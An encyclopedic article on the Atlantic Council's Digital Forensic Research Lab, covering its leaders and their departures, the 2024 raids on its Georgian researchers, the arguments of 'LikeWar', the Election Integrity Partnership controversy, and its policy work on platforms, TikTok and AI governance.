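# The leadership of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab: Graham Brookie, Emerson Brooking, Rose Jackson and senior staff

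## Who has run DFRLab, and who has left

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is a research group at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, DC. Its staff investigate how governments and other groups manipulate what people see online. By DFRLab's own account, they also write policy recommendations and train outsiders to run such investigations. They use open-source research, which relies only on publicly available material such as posts, images, satellite pictures and web records. They usually study disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is a broader term that includes material people spread in good faith. Disinformation is a common tool of influence operations, which are coordinated and often concealed efforts to change what a target audience believes or does. The Atlantic Council counts more than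 1,000 DFRLab investigations since 2016.

In May 2024, Andy Carvin, Emerson Brooking and Rose Jackson headed the lab and its policy arm under Graham Brookie. All three have since left. Brookie still held the top post in late 2026.

### Who is responsible for what

The present structure dates from 21 May 2024, when the Atlantic Council (2024) announced the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, or ACtech, which groups five programs. One of them was new, formed to combine training courses that the others had been running separately. The Council named a head for each program.

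| Program | Work | Head in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | Exposing information manipulation | Andy Carvin and Emerson Brooking |
| Democracy + Tech Initiative | Policy on how technology is funded, built and governed | Rose Jackson |
| GeoTech Center | AI, data, space and climate | Raul Brens Jr. (acting) |
| Cyber Statecraft Initiative | Cybersecurity and conflict in cyberspace | Trey Herr |
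| Capacity Building Initiative | Training | Safa Shahwan Edwards |

Brookie oversees all five as vice president. Much of the job is coordinating the Council's technology work with its other centers. For instance, Brookie is supposed to work with the Scowcroft Center on defense technology and the Europe Center on transatlantic cooperation.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles is senior director of ACtech and, according to the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*, oversees the same five programs. The titles suggest that she runs them and reports to Brookie, though the Council does not explain how the two divide the work. She was not among the leaders it listed in May 2024, so she presumably took the post later. She previously worked on AI policy in government, as director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and then as a senior policy adviser in the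 White House science office, where she co-chaired a task force on a national AI research resource. After that she was special assistant for AI at the National Science Foundation.

DFRLab and the Democracy + Tech Initiative are less clearly separate than the table suggests. The initiative began inside DFRLab in 2021, and the Council's 2024 announcement presented it as a separate program alongside the lab. Yet DFRLab's staff biography of Konstantinos Komaitis still places the initiative "at the Digital Forensic Research Lab". In November 2026, the Atlantic Council still described ACtech as having the five-part structure.

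### The founding team

DFRLab says its founders set it up in 2016 to analyze the disinformation around Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and to prove with open-source methods that Russia was present there.

Maks Czuperski, Ben Nimmo and Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, were already working together in the spring of 2016. They and two others wrote *Distract Deceive Destroy*, a report built on digital forensics that the Atlantic Council published that April. The three also helped write *Breaking Aleppo*, a February 2017 study of the last months of the battle for that Syrian city. By then Czuperski was DFRLab's director and Higgins was a nonresident senior fellow, according to the archive in the Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab*. Naz Durakoglu joined as senior fellow and strategist in March 2017.

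So Czuperski held the director's title before Brookie arrived, which seems to conflict with the Council's 2024 description of Brookie as "the founding director of DFRLab". According to DFRLab's current staff biography, *Graham Brookie*, he became director when the lab "was launched as a center", so he may well have been the first head of the center, while Czuperski ran the project that came before it. Either way, Czuperski was the first to direct DFRLab.

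Nimmo, a former journalist and NATO press officer, was a founding member of DFRLab, though later biographies call him a co-founder. He worked there from 2016 to 2019, studying information operations around elections in the United States, France, Germany, Brazil, Mexico and India, according to RSA Conference's *Ben Nimmo*. He then became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, and later global lead of threat intelligence at Meta. He started at OpenAI in February 2024. By June he was briefing national security officials in Washington on evidence that Russia, China and other countries were using ChatGPT to write political posts, according to a Washington Post profile reprinted in the Sun Journal. In June 2026 OpenAI listed him as principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team.

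### Brookie's rise

Brookie came from the Obama White House and the National Security Council. His longest job there was as adviser to the president's top aide on homeland security, counterterrorism and cybersecurity. His last was in strategic communications, focused on digital strategy. He joined the Atlantic Council in May 2017 as DFRLab's managing editor. The Atlantic Council made him director while the team was in Berlin running 360/OS, its open-source research summit, which puts the appointment in June 2018.

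By May 2024 Graham Brookie was a vice president of the Council. A staff page that lists his work up to November 2026 gives his full title as vice president for technology programs and strategy, and senior director of DFRLab. He therefore oversees five programs and also holds a post in one of them, DFRLab. According to the same page, he built the lab from a start-up to more than three dozen staff in seventeen countries. The page also gives 2019 as the launch year of the Democracy + Tech Initiative, which appears to be a mistake, since DFRLab announced the launch in June 2021.

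### Carvin, Brooking and Jackson

Two people who would run the lab with Brookie joined within about a week of each other. On 28 February 2019, the Council announced Andy Carvin as a senior fellow in charge of training (DFRLab, *Andy Carvin named Senior Fellow at Digital Forensic Research Lab*, 2019). Carvin had founded National Public Radio's social media desk and become known for covering the Arab Spring through Twitter. He later became DFRLab's research director and managing editor, overseeing what it investigated and published.

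Brooking followed on 8 March. He had been a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and had coauthored *LikeWar* (2018), a book on the use of social media as a weapon. The Atlantic Council (2019) said that as resident fellow he would turn DFRLab's research into policy and study how information manipulation affects international security. From 2022 to 2023 he took leave to advise the Pentagon's policy office on cyber issues, where he helped write the Defense Department's 2023 cyber strategy. By May 2024 he had returned and was directing DFRLab with Carvin. He was later director of strategy and resident senior fellow, responsible for the lab's efforts to identify, expose and disrupt foreign information manipulation.

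Before joining DFRLab, Jackson worked for the National Democratic Institute with parties and parliaments in East and Southern Africa, and advised the International Organization for Migration in Benghazi during the 2011 Libyan uprising. She advised Senator Chris Coons on foreign policy, then became chief of staff of the State Department's human rights bureau under Obama. At the Open Society Foundations, she led a project on reforming US aid to foreign militaries and police. She then founded Beacon, a company whose platform was meant to make civic and political action easier. An early biography, Just Security's *Rose Jackson*, lists her as DFRLab's director of policy. On 17 June 2021, she became the first head of the Democracy + Tech Initiative. DFRLab's announcement that day, *Atlantic Council’s Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative* (2021), gives the initiative's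 aims, which include putting human rights at the center of technology debates and connecting policy communities that rarely talk to one another.

Five other staff members matter for the arguments that follow. Kenton Thibaut covers China's information campaigns and its financing of digital infrastructure abroad. Konstantinos Komaitis, a resident senior fellow who came from the Internet Society and The New York Times, leads the Council's work on global digital governance. Mark Scott writes on the European Union's digital policy. Eto Buziashvili follows Russian influence, especially in Georgia. Esteban Ponce de León has studied how Grok, X's chatbot, handled fact-checking during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. The first four were still publishing through the Atlantic Council between July and September 2026.

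### The departures

Carvin was the first to leave. His last listed piece for the lab, a review of its work in 2024, appeared in January 2025. By May he was describing himself on Bluesky as DFRLab's former managing editor and director of research, so he left between those months. DFRLab's *Andy Carvin* confirms the departure but gives no reason and names no successor. At least some of his work passed to Layla Mashkoor, the lab's deputy director of research, who wrote the annual review for 2025.

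Jackson had left by May 2026, when the Atlantic Council was already describing her directorship in the past tense. The Atlantic Council's *Rose Jackson* biography now lists her as "Former Director", again without a date, reason, successor or new post. But a copy of DFRLab's *Rose Jackson* from August 2026 still lists her as the current director, so DFRLab's website was at least three months behind the Atlantic Council's, though both belong to the same organization.

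Brooking's record is even less clear, and his pages may also have been updated late. The Atlantic Council's biography *Emerson T. Brooking* listed him as director of strategy in January 2026, as did DFRLab's *Emerson T. Brooking* in April. By July, the Atlantic Council's page listed him only as a resident senior fellow. Another version of DFRLab's page lists him as a "Former Resident Senior Fellow", and the latest work on it is a group article on AI and geopolitics from January 2026. He may have given up the director's title in the spring and left after July, or he may equally have left early in the year without anyone updating the other pages. It is safe to say only that he left during 2026, probably after January. The pages don't give his reasons for leaving or his next job.

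Some less senior staff have also left. DFRLab's *Valentin Châtelet* lists Châtelet as a former research associate, though he was still publishing investigations of Russian operations in Moldova in December 2025. The Atlantic Council also lists Iain Robertson as a former deputy managing editor. The lab continues to publish, and DFRLab's *Latest Research* shows new investigations in October and November 2026, both on Armenia's elections.

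### Raids, a paused program and money

The strongest pressure on the staff came from the Georgian government, which they were writing about. On the morning of 24 October 2024, two days before Georgia's parliamentary election, officials from the Finance Ministry's investigative service raided the Tbilisi homes of two DFRLab researchers, Sopo Gelava and Eto Buziashvili, and took their electronic devices. Brookie said in a statement (Atlantic Council, 2024) that the authorities had neither detained nor charged the researchers. He called their work "independent, non-partisan" and asked for their safety and the return of their property. He did not accuse the government of retaliation, and wrote that the Council trusted the authorities to "provide more clarity on their actions". His wording was careful, perhaps necessarily, because the two researchers were still in Tbilisi.

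Gelava reported that investigators said they were looking into alleged tax evasion by a company the Council had contracted for employment services, according to Caucasus Watch's *Finance Ministry Raids Homes of Atlantic Council Staff in Georgia; Devices Seized*. That would not obviously require searching the homes of two researchers just before a vote. Both women had written about Russian efforts to sway the election toward the ruling Georgian Dream party, according to The Hill's *Georgian government officials raid American think tank staff members’ homes*, and Buziashvili had published an article on that subject the day before. Investigators might have had a second reason to search Gelava's home, because her husband is a politician who co-founded a new party, but that doesn't explain the search of Buziashvili's. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes the tax explanation hard to take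 at face value.

Five days after the raids, the US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors human rights in Europe, published *Chairman Wilson Expresses Condemns Georgian Government Actions* (2024). In it, the commission's chairman, Representative Joe Wilson, said that Georgia had also frozen the two researchers' bank accounts. Both women continued working, with Gelava publishing an investigation of Russia-linked websites targeting Georgia in November 2025 and Buziashvili writing about Russia's AI exports in September 2026.

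DFRLab has run Digital Sherlocks, a training program for open-source investigators, since 2019. In 2023 the program included more than a thousand people across 146 countries. Around January 2026 DFRLab announced that it would return that year "after a pause", and referred to a "challenging time for our community". The announcement did not give the length or cause of the pause.

Funding cuts may explain some departures, but the evidence here concerns the wider field and doesn't establish that DFRLab lost a US government grant or that anyone lost a job because of one. The Trump administration began halting grants across the field in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Cuts Starve Internet Watchdogs That Fight Disinformation* (2025) reports that by late February fact-checking groups were bracing for shortfalls of up to 80%, and one in Kosovo had already ended its television show. Tech Policy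 Press' *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* reports that the National Science Foundation cut off support for research aimed at combating disinformation in April. Carvin left DFRLab in those same months. In its review of the year, DFRLab (2025) wrote of "challenges and turbulence" but mentioned no funding loss. It also described new work with the Canadian government, including an academy for detecting digital transnational repression, the online targeting of exiles and critics abroad by the states they left.

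DFRLab may have shrunk, but its published staff numbers are not conclusive. Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*, an older biography, lists more than 50 experts on six continents, while the lab now describes itself as having more than 30 experts and staff on five. Neither figure is dated, and "experts" may once have included unpaid or part-time fellows, so some of the drop could reflect a change in who is counted.

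## What Brookie and Brooking have argued about disinformation

Before Brooking joined DFRLab in 2019, he and P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, had concluded that social media was changing war more than anything since the telegraph. They made this argument in The Atlantic in October 2016, after more than a year of tracking how online chatter fed into violence in dozens of armed conflicts. The article also ran in Defense One as *War Goes Viral* (2016). Two years later they turned it into a book, *LikeWar*, in which they argue that the internet has become a battlefield where power comes from commanding attention. Singer told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, that cyberwar means hacking computer networks, while "likewar" means hacking the people who use them.

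### The argument of *LikeWar*

The argument begins with how companies designed their platforms. Engineers made social media addictive by rewarding each post with likes and replies, and the algorithms that choose what people see favor whatever spreads. A post gains an advantage by making people angry, not by being true. Brooking told Knowledge at Wharton that studies had repeatedly found that anger and outrage travel farthest and fastest. People also prefer to listen to those who are like them, a tendency researchers call homophily. In 2016 Singer and Brooking cited an analysis of 11.5 million tweets about the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in November 2012, which found that only 10% of the conversation took place between supporters of opposing sides.

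States and armed groups then learn to exploit this. Singer and Brooking found that the successful ones use the same methods as advertisers and celebrities. They tell a story, provoke emotion, seem authentic, build a community and flood the network with material. The Islamic State did all of this. One analyst counted nearly 1,150 batches of propaganda from its 35 production units in one month. Its fighters also posted pictures of their cats and reminisced about childhood films, much as a pop star mixes promotion with small personal messages.

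Russia was less interested in winning people over. Young Russians in "troll factories" ran dozens of invented personas in 12-hour shifts, and a European Union official told Singer and Brooking that the aim was to make people "disbelieve anything". Ben Nimmo, a founding member of DFRLab, had summed up the Russian method in four verbs: dismiss, distort, distract and dismay. Singer and Brooking add a fifth, divide, as Hodges (2019) points out in *Like War*.

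Finally, what happens online changes what happens offline. The authors borrow an idea from Carl von Clausewitz, the 19th-century Prussian theorist of war, that a country can win a war by breaking its enemy's spirit without destroying the enemy's army. They concede that earlier attempts nearly always failed. British listeners laughed at Nazi radio during the Blitz, and the North Vietnamese used American leaflets as toilet paper. But social media lets anyone find a few dozen sympathizers among millions of strangers and try to influence them directly, at almost no cost.

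Governments can also lose control of the anger they stir up. In October 2015 a US destroyer sailed through contested waters near China, and Chinese internet users who had grown up with official nationalism criticized their own military for not fighting. Singer and Brooking think such anger could limit leaders' choices in a crisis.

### The fall of Mosul

The book's main evidence that social media succeeds where leaflets and radio failed is the Islamic State's capture of Mosul, a northern Iraqi city of 1.8 million people, in the summer of 2014. The group announced its invasion with the hashtag #AllEyesOnISIS. Supporters and automated accounts pushed the hashtag to the top of Arabic Twitter, helped by a smartphone app that posted on its users' behalf, as many as 40,000 times in one day. Residents and soldiers in the group's path saw videos of it torturing and executing people who resisted.

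According to Singer and Brooking, Iraqi soldiers followed the advance on their phones and began asking each other whether to run. Thousands left, most of the police followed, and nearly half a million civilians fled. About 1,500 fighters then took the city almost without a battle.

The 2016 article described a garrison of 25,000. The 2018 book reported that only about 10,000 were there, and that the rest had deserted or been invented by corrupt officers to collect their pay. That cuts the defenders' advantage from about seventeen to one to less than seven to one. Their defeat is still remarkable, but less of it needs to be explained by the hashtag.

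It also strengthens the rival explanation, that the Iraqi army was already falling apart. Its soldiers lacked training and often pay, they and the police barely trusted each other, and Sunni civilians trusted neither. Singer and Brooking report all of this but don't separate the effect of these problems from that of the propaganda. An army in that state might have run from 1,500 determined attackers who didn't use social media at all. Mosul is decent evidence that propaganda can hasten the collapse of a failing army, but not that it can break a sound one.

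Some reviewers doubted that any of this was new. Singer and Brooking themselves compare Mosul with the fall of France in 1940, when German forces used radio to coordinate their tanks and spread panic. *LikeWar but Not Quite War*, a review from the Marine Corps University Foundation, uses the comparison as evidence against them, since it suggests that communications technology was already doing this in 1940. Schake (2018), in *Social Media as War?*, asked how social media differs from talk radio and television, which also let people choose news that confirms their views. The book gives part of the answer, which is that radio listeners can't easily broadcast back or message the soldiers on the other side. This difference changes who can take part, but it doesn't show that propaganda works better on social media.

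### What the authors want done

Rosenzweig (2018), in *The Death of Cyber Utopia*, was much more impressed. A former Homeland Security official, he called *LikeWar* a must-read but complained that it was "long on problems but short on solutions". That is a little unfair, because the last chapter contains plenty of proposals.

Singer and Brooking want the US government to copy Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states, which teach citizens to recognize manipulation and publicly track foreign campaigns. They also want it to revive something like the Active Measures Working Group, a Cold War body in which spies, diplomats, broadcasters and educators worked together to expose false stories planted by the KGB. They argue that companies should stop claiming to be neutral, work out how people might abuse a new feature before releasing it, and preserve evidence. Of the major platforms, only Reddit had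 kept its known fake Russian accounts available for public examination.

The authors recommend that ordinary users quickly leave a page to see what other sites say, a habit Stanford researchers observed in professional fact-checkers. The researchers asked undergraduates, historians with doctorates and fact-checkers to judge online information. The first two groups tended to stay on the page and study it closely, and did badly. The fact-checkers caught manipulation faster and more often.

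Rosenzweig has a point, though, about the limits of these measures. Most would help people cope with platforms that reward whatever spreads, but few would change what those platforms reward. He also thought the book avoided a harder problem. American free-speech law rests partly on the hope that true speech will defeat false speech if people have time to argue. If Singer and Brooking are right about virality, that hope may be mistaken, and they don't say what should replace it.

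### Brookie and digital resilience

Brookie worries more about loss of trust than about war. In an interview during the pandemic for The Durango Herald's *Durango High School graduate leads laboratory exposing misinformation*, he described a growing perception that "everything you see online might be fake". People who believe this lose trust in information, then in institutions, and eventually in each other. He thinks disinformation therefore damages democracy as a whole, even when a particular lie fails, and that everyone has a part in countering it.

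Brookie's biography for a 2019 conference describes DFRLab's role as publishing "what it can prove, or disprove, in real-time". Open-source research suits that rule because readers can check the reasoning against the same posts and satellite pictures. That helps if distrust is the problem, since readers don't have to trust the lab.

Brookie calls the public's part "digital resilience." In an October 2018 radio interview reproduced by the Atlantic Council (2018), he said this means checking another source before believing a post that seems overly emotional or not quite right. He also advises against trying to win arguments, because he thinks people are more likely to accept a correction if they have room to find it themselves. He avoids the phrase "fake news" because politicians use it to attack journalists.

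Asking people to be more skeptical conflicts somewhat with the worry that they already believe nothing, especially if Russia's aim is general disbelief. Brookie's answer seems to be that skepticism should send people to a second source, so that it helps them find things out and is less likely to end in cynicism. But people who are told to be skeptical may not check a second source.

Checking sources also can't stop people who spread harmful material without believing it. In April 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, imitating the previous month's mosque killings in Christchurch, New Zealand. His manifesto spread across hundreds of web addresses despite the platforms' efforts to block it. According to DFRLab's *Christchurch-Style Terrorism Reaches American Shores*, the people who worked hardest to get around the blocks were curious or outraged onlookers, not white nationalists.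 One Twitter user split a blocked link in two and told followers how to put it back together. None of these onlookers seemed persuaded by the text, so teaching them to doubt it would not have stopped them from sharing it.

### Do these campaigns change minds?

Brookie and Brooking both assume that influence operations do substantial harm, and the most obvious way would be by changing what people believe. Gregory Eady and colleagues tested whether Russia's best-known operation did this in a 2023 study in Nature Communications. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds, to see whether people who could have seen more posts from Russian accounts changed their views more than others.

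They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it went to people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Even in the last month of the campaign, the average user was exposed to about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. In 2020, Christopher Bail and colleagues had similarly found that interacting with Russian accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behavior among 1,239 American Twitter users, whom they studied for a month in late 2017.

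Neither study was an experiment, and neither covered Facebook or Instagram, where Russia was also active. But their results fit evidence that Singer and Brooking had cited in 2016. In a study of five years of Facebook activity, people believed and shared stories that matched their existing views and that many of their friends had already shared. This implies propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

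The best reply is that the damage may occur outside what such studies measure. Singer told Knowledge at Wharton that bots had produced a third of the online conversation about Brexit, and that journalists choose what to cover partly by what is trending. If a fake trend becomes a newspaper story, people who never saw the fake accounts will read it too, and a comparison of exposed and unexposed users would miss that effect. Averages can also hide effects on small groups. The Islamic State recruited some 30,000 foreign fighters, a tiny share of those who saw its videos but enough to matter a great deal.

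Eady and colleagues made the related suggestion that the long argument over Russian interference may itself have made Americans doubt their elections. This is uncomfortable for DFRLab because it implies that publicizing a weak operation can help it succeed. These replies are plausible but mostly untested. Singer's figure for Brexit, for instance, measures how much the bots posted, not what journalists did with those posts.

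There is fairly strong evidence that Russian accounts on Twitter did not persuade many American voters in 2016. That evidence has much less bearing on false claims from famous Americans with millions of followers, which became DFRLab's main concern in the 2020 election. These claims were also politically riskier to study, since the people making them were often politicians speaking under their own names.

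### The Election Integrity Partnership

DFRLab partnered with the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and the company Graphika on a project to track false claims about voting in 2020. Brookie and Brooking led the lab's team, which included 13 research assistants and communications staff.

The Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report* traces the idea for the partnership to four Stanford-funded students interning at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. They had noticed that no federal agency was responsible for correcting false election claims that began inside the United States. The partners launched the project in July 2020, a hundred days before the vote, after consulting CISA.

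They limited it to four kinds of content: false information about voting procedures, attempts to scare people away from voting, encouragement of fraud, and baseless claims that the results were illegitimate. It did not cover claims about a candidate's character or record.

Each report became a "ticket", which moved through three stages:

- **Detection.** Junior analysts searched public posts and took in tips from outside groups. They archived the material, looked for an existing fact-check and rated how serious the case was.
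- **Assessment.** Senior analysts traced where the claim had come from and how it had spread, and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement.
- **Mitigation.** Managers from the partner organizations decided whether to publish something, keep watching, contact election officials or alert a platform.

Analysts could also alert platforms. Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok and several other companies had access to the ticketing system, and the partners were supposed to tag a company only when a post appeared to break its published rules. The company then decided what to do. Election officials sent reports to a nonprofit center that coordinates election security, and the center's reports also went into the partnership's system.

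One case began on 13 October 2020, when a civil society group reported a Facebook post giving advice about marks on ballots. The advice was well meant but wrong in some states. An analyst found people copying it word for word on several platforms, and a more senior colleague tagged Facebook and Twitter. A manager alerted the election security center, and the team kept the ticket open until the platforms responded.

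Analysts logged 269 tickets in the two months to 1 November and 240 more in the next three days. *The Long Fuse*, the Election Integrity Partnership's report, reports that 72% of tickets concerned attempts to delegitimize the election. The main repeat spreaders were verified accounts belonging to partisan media, influencers and politicians, including President Trump and his family.

The partners described the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as the culmination of months of such claims. They documented how isolated stories about ballots grew into a general story of a stolen election, and then led to online organizing and street protests. This is better evidence of influence than a count of bot posts, but it doesn't show how many of the rioters would have come anyway, since they had heard the same claims from the president on television. The partners also admitted that their remedies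 could backfire, because removing posts sometimes fed the belief that platforms were hiding the truth.

### Was it censorship by proxy?

House Republicans argued that the partnership let the government do indirectly what the First Amendment bars it from doing itself. At a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Representative Dan Bishop called the arrangement a "censorship laundering enterprise". The next month, the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government accused CISA of having "colluded" with technology companies and disinformation researchers to censor Americans. The subcommittee later published a list of Republicans whose posts the partnership had examined, including Trump and Senators Thom Tillis and Ted Cruz, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*.

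The subcommittee published a July 2020 email in which Brookie told Atlantic Council colleagues that the partnership had been set up "at the request of DHS/CISA". This gives the agency a larger role than the partners' report does, in which the students had the idea and CISA was consulted. Brookie may have been simplifying for colleagues, but the email makes it hard to argue that CISA was uninvolved. It is not evidence that the agency told anyone to remove a post.

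The partners replied that the project was independent and that the platforms made their own decisions. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Renée DiResta of SIO testifies before the Committee on House Administration* describes the partnership as a nonpartisan coalition that studied rumors about elections. Platforms labeled, removed or restricted about 35% of the web addresses the partnership reported to them, by the partners' count. They would presumably have acted on far more if they had been under orders. Jankowicz (2025), who had briefly led a Homeland Security board on disinformation and was not part of the project, told a House subcommittee that the "censorship industrial complex" was a fiction.

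The critics are right that officials' complaints could reach platforms through the partnership, and that it tracked political speech by Americans. They have a weaker case on bias. The partnership examined claims about the voting process, and in 2020 the losing candidate and his supporters made many false ones, so a neutral project would also have flagged more Republicans than Democrats.

A more serious problem is how analysts decided which claims were false. They found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of the tickets within the project's scope. Some of the rest concerned incitement to violence, which nobody can fact-check. Not every ticket led to a report to a platform, but analysts working in four-hour shifts sometimes had to make their own judgments about disputed claims just before an election.

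The courts did not settle the dispute. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from working with the partnership to suppress lawful speech. An appeals court removed that part of the order in September, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the rest, 6–3, in Murthy v. Missouri.

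The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in future. The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment or whether the partnership's work was lawful. The three dissenters thought that White House pressure on Facebook over COVID-19 posts was probably unconstitutional.

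## Rules for platforms and AI: Rose Jackson and the policy staff

The Supreme Court left open how far officials may go in pressing platforms to remove posts. Rose Jackson's Democracy + Tech Initiative worked on the wider question of what rules democracies should openly write for technology. The Atlantic Council's *Democracy + Tech Initiative* argues that how people fund, build and govern technology affects whether democratic societies can survive. It says democracies need a coherent approach centered on human rights because many governments are taking an increasingly forceful authoritarian one.

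The initiative's aims include looking beyond current "flash points" and giving people around the world a say in decisions about global technology. Both reflect Jackson's central claim that democracies should agree on principles first and then apply them to each new product or scandal, rather than regulate whatever is in the news.

Principles often conflict. Removing a threatening post protects one person's safety but limits another's speech, and a commitment to human rights doesn't settle which should take priority. Democracies also disagree with each other. DFRLab's *Digital Policy* lists an August 2026 study by Mark Scott, a senior fellow at the initiative, on the "trust deficit" between the European Union and the United States. Five years after Jackson's initiative began, the coherent democratic approach it seeks still seems a long way off.

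### Scaling Trust on the Web

The initiative applied its ideas to platforms in *Scaling Trust on the Web*, which the Atlantic Council released on 21 June 2023. The report deals with trust and safety, the work companies do to limit harassment, fraud, child abuse and other harms on their services. Kat Duffy directed the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web, which produced the report, and Jackson helped introduce it at the launch.

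The task force found that this work was becoming a profession, but that much of the expertise lay outside the companies, in universities, newsrooms and civil society groups. It wanted companies to work more closely with these outside experts, and better protection for them, because people who expose abuse often become targets of it. It also thought the field could learn from older ones such as cybersecurity, and from video game companies, which have long had to manage how strangers treat each other.

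The task force also blamed market failures. A company pays for its whole safety team, but its users and the public bear much of the harm from abuse, so companies tend to spend too little on safety. The task force looked to governments and foundations to change those incentives and make up the shortfall.

The most serious objection to this report is that such cooperation gives officials an indirect way to influence speech. House Republicans made the same objection to the Election Integrity Partnership. The task force could fairly reply that much trust and safety work concerns fraud and child abuse, which hardly anyone defends, but that reply is much weaker where the work involves political speech.

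Since 2023 the European Union has come closest to what the task force wanted. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and pay for outside audits, and it gives approved researchers a way to request data. The EU adopted the law in 2022, before the task force's report came out, so the report didn't lead to it. The United States has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The Trump administration made cuts to disinformation research, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program.

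*Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026) describes a similar decline in the forums where companies, governments and researchers used to meet. Some have struggled to keep their participants or cope with polarized politics, and money and attention have moved to AI. Paul Ash has an interest in defending this kind of cooperation because the Christchurch Call Foundation, which he runs, depends on it. But his account suggests that the task force's main remedy, more collaboration, has become harder to carry out.

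### What was special about TikTok?

The initiative's February 2024 report, *TikTok: Hate the Game, Not the Player*, mostly faulted the wider system TikTok operates in rather than TikTok itself. The risk specific to TikTok came from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Chinese law can oblige companies to help the state's intelligence services, so Beijing might demand Americans' data or press ByteDance to change what the app recommends.

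Other risks were common to the whole industry. American platforms also collect huge amounts of personal data and choose what people see with algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. A foreign government can buy data from American brokers or run fake accounts on American platforms. A ban on TikTok would prevent neither, so the report gave more weight to rules for every company.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. The same package contained no general privacy law, but it closed one of the other ways China could get Americans' sensitive data by barring data brokers from selling it to China and other adversaries.

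The Supreme Court made the best argument against the report, though not in response to it, when it unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The justices accepted the government's concern that China could gather data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and held that Congress could deal with the most pressing case without regulating everyone else at the same time. They didn't decide whether fear of manipulation alone would have been enough to uphold the law.

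That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Congress had no right to single out TikTok. The report's more practical point still holds, because a ban or sale does little about the risks that other platforms share. Trump delayed enforcement, and Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes a later deal to transfer TikTok to US control, which Beijing had previously ruled out. A new owner should reduce the risk specific to TikTok, at least if ByteDance gives up real control of the algorithm, but it doesn't make any other platform's algorithm easier to inspect.

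### Komaitis and regional rules for AI

By 2026 the policy staff were asking similar questions about AI. Konstantinos Komaitis has focused on who gets to write the rules. In a December 2025 article listed by DFRLab, he warned that the United States risked being left out as the G20 moved ahead on AI governance. The next month he discussed the United Nations, which was about to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel.

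In *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, by Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, Komaitis forecast that the Dialogue would be global in form but "geopolitical in substance". Nearly every state would have a place to discuss AI, but the European Union would keep pushing regulation based on rights and risk, the United States would prefer voluntary standards, and China would promote cooperation while defending state control. Governments would agree on scientific assessments and voluntary principles but avoid binding limits on autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and information manipulation.

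The UN's Global AI Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. A week earlier, Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, complained that people were paying too little attention to its geopolitical context. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* largely supports his view. Participants in that summer's meetings generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation of AI and more data on how people use it, but China was planning alternative institutions.

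After Geneva, Komaitis proposed a more decentralized system of AI governance in an article for the Atlantic Council. Companies increasingly deploy AI in societies that have little influence over its standards. Many languages remain poorly represented, and tests developed in a handful of countries don't always show how a system behaves elsewhere. Komaitis worries that governance will become "an exported product". He wants regional trust and safety networks to build expertise in local conditions and contribute to shared international baselines. He cites the Smart Africa AI Council as an example of regional cooperation already under way.

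Regional testing is a sensible way to find failures that a laboratory in California would miss. A tester who speaks Hausa or Amharic is more likely to notice when a model gives dangerous medical advice in that language. It is less clear how a regional network would make a company fix what it finds. Komaitis himself wrote in January that smaller states remain dependent on the powers that control most AI talent, money and computing power. Regional testing doesn't change that unless enough countries act together to threaten a company's access to their markets.

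### Russia's "sovereign AI"

Another problem for regional rules, raised in Eto Buziashvili's work, is that some governments want AI to reflect local conditions so that they can censor it. Buziashvili, a former adviser to Georgia's National Security Council, now shapes strategy for the lab's work on Russia, according to DFRLab's *Eto Buziashvili*. She examined Russia's first federal AI law in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, shortly before the law took effect on 1 September 2026.

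The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". A sovereign model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it fully. A national model may use foreign components with open licenses. Both must generate their answers and store their data in Russian-owned data centers inside Russia, and pass a government check that they respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

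The law doesn't list forbidden questions. Buziashvili argues that a list is unnecessary because developers who want official status have good reason to censor their models in advance, beyond what the rules require. She cites a 2025 study that found Russian models, including GigaChat and YandexGPT, often refused outright to answer certain queries. In April 2026 the deputy minister whose department drafted the law said that AI should be able to block some questions.

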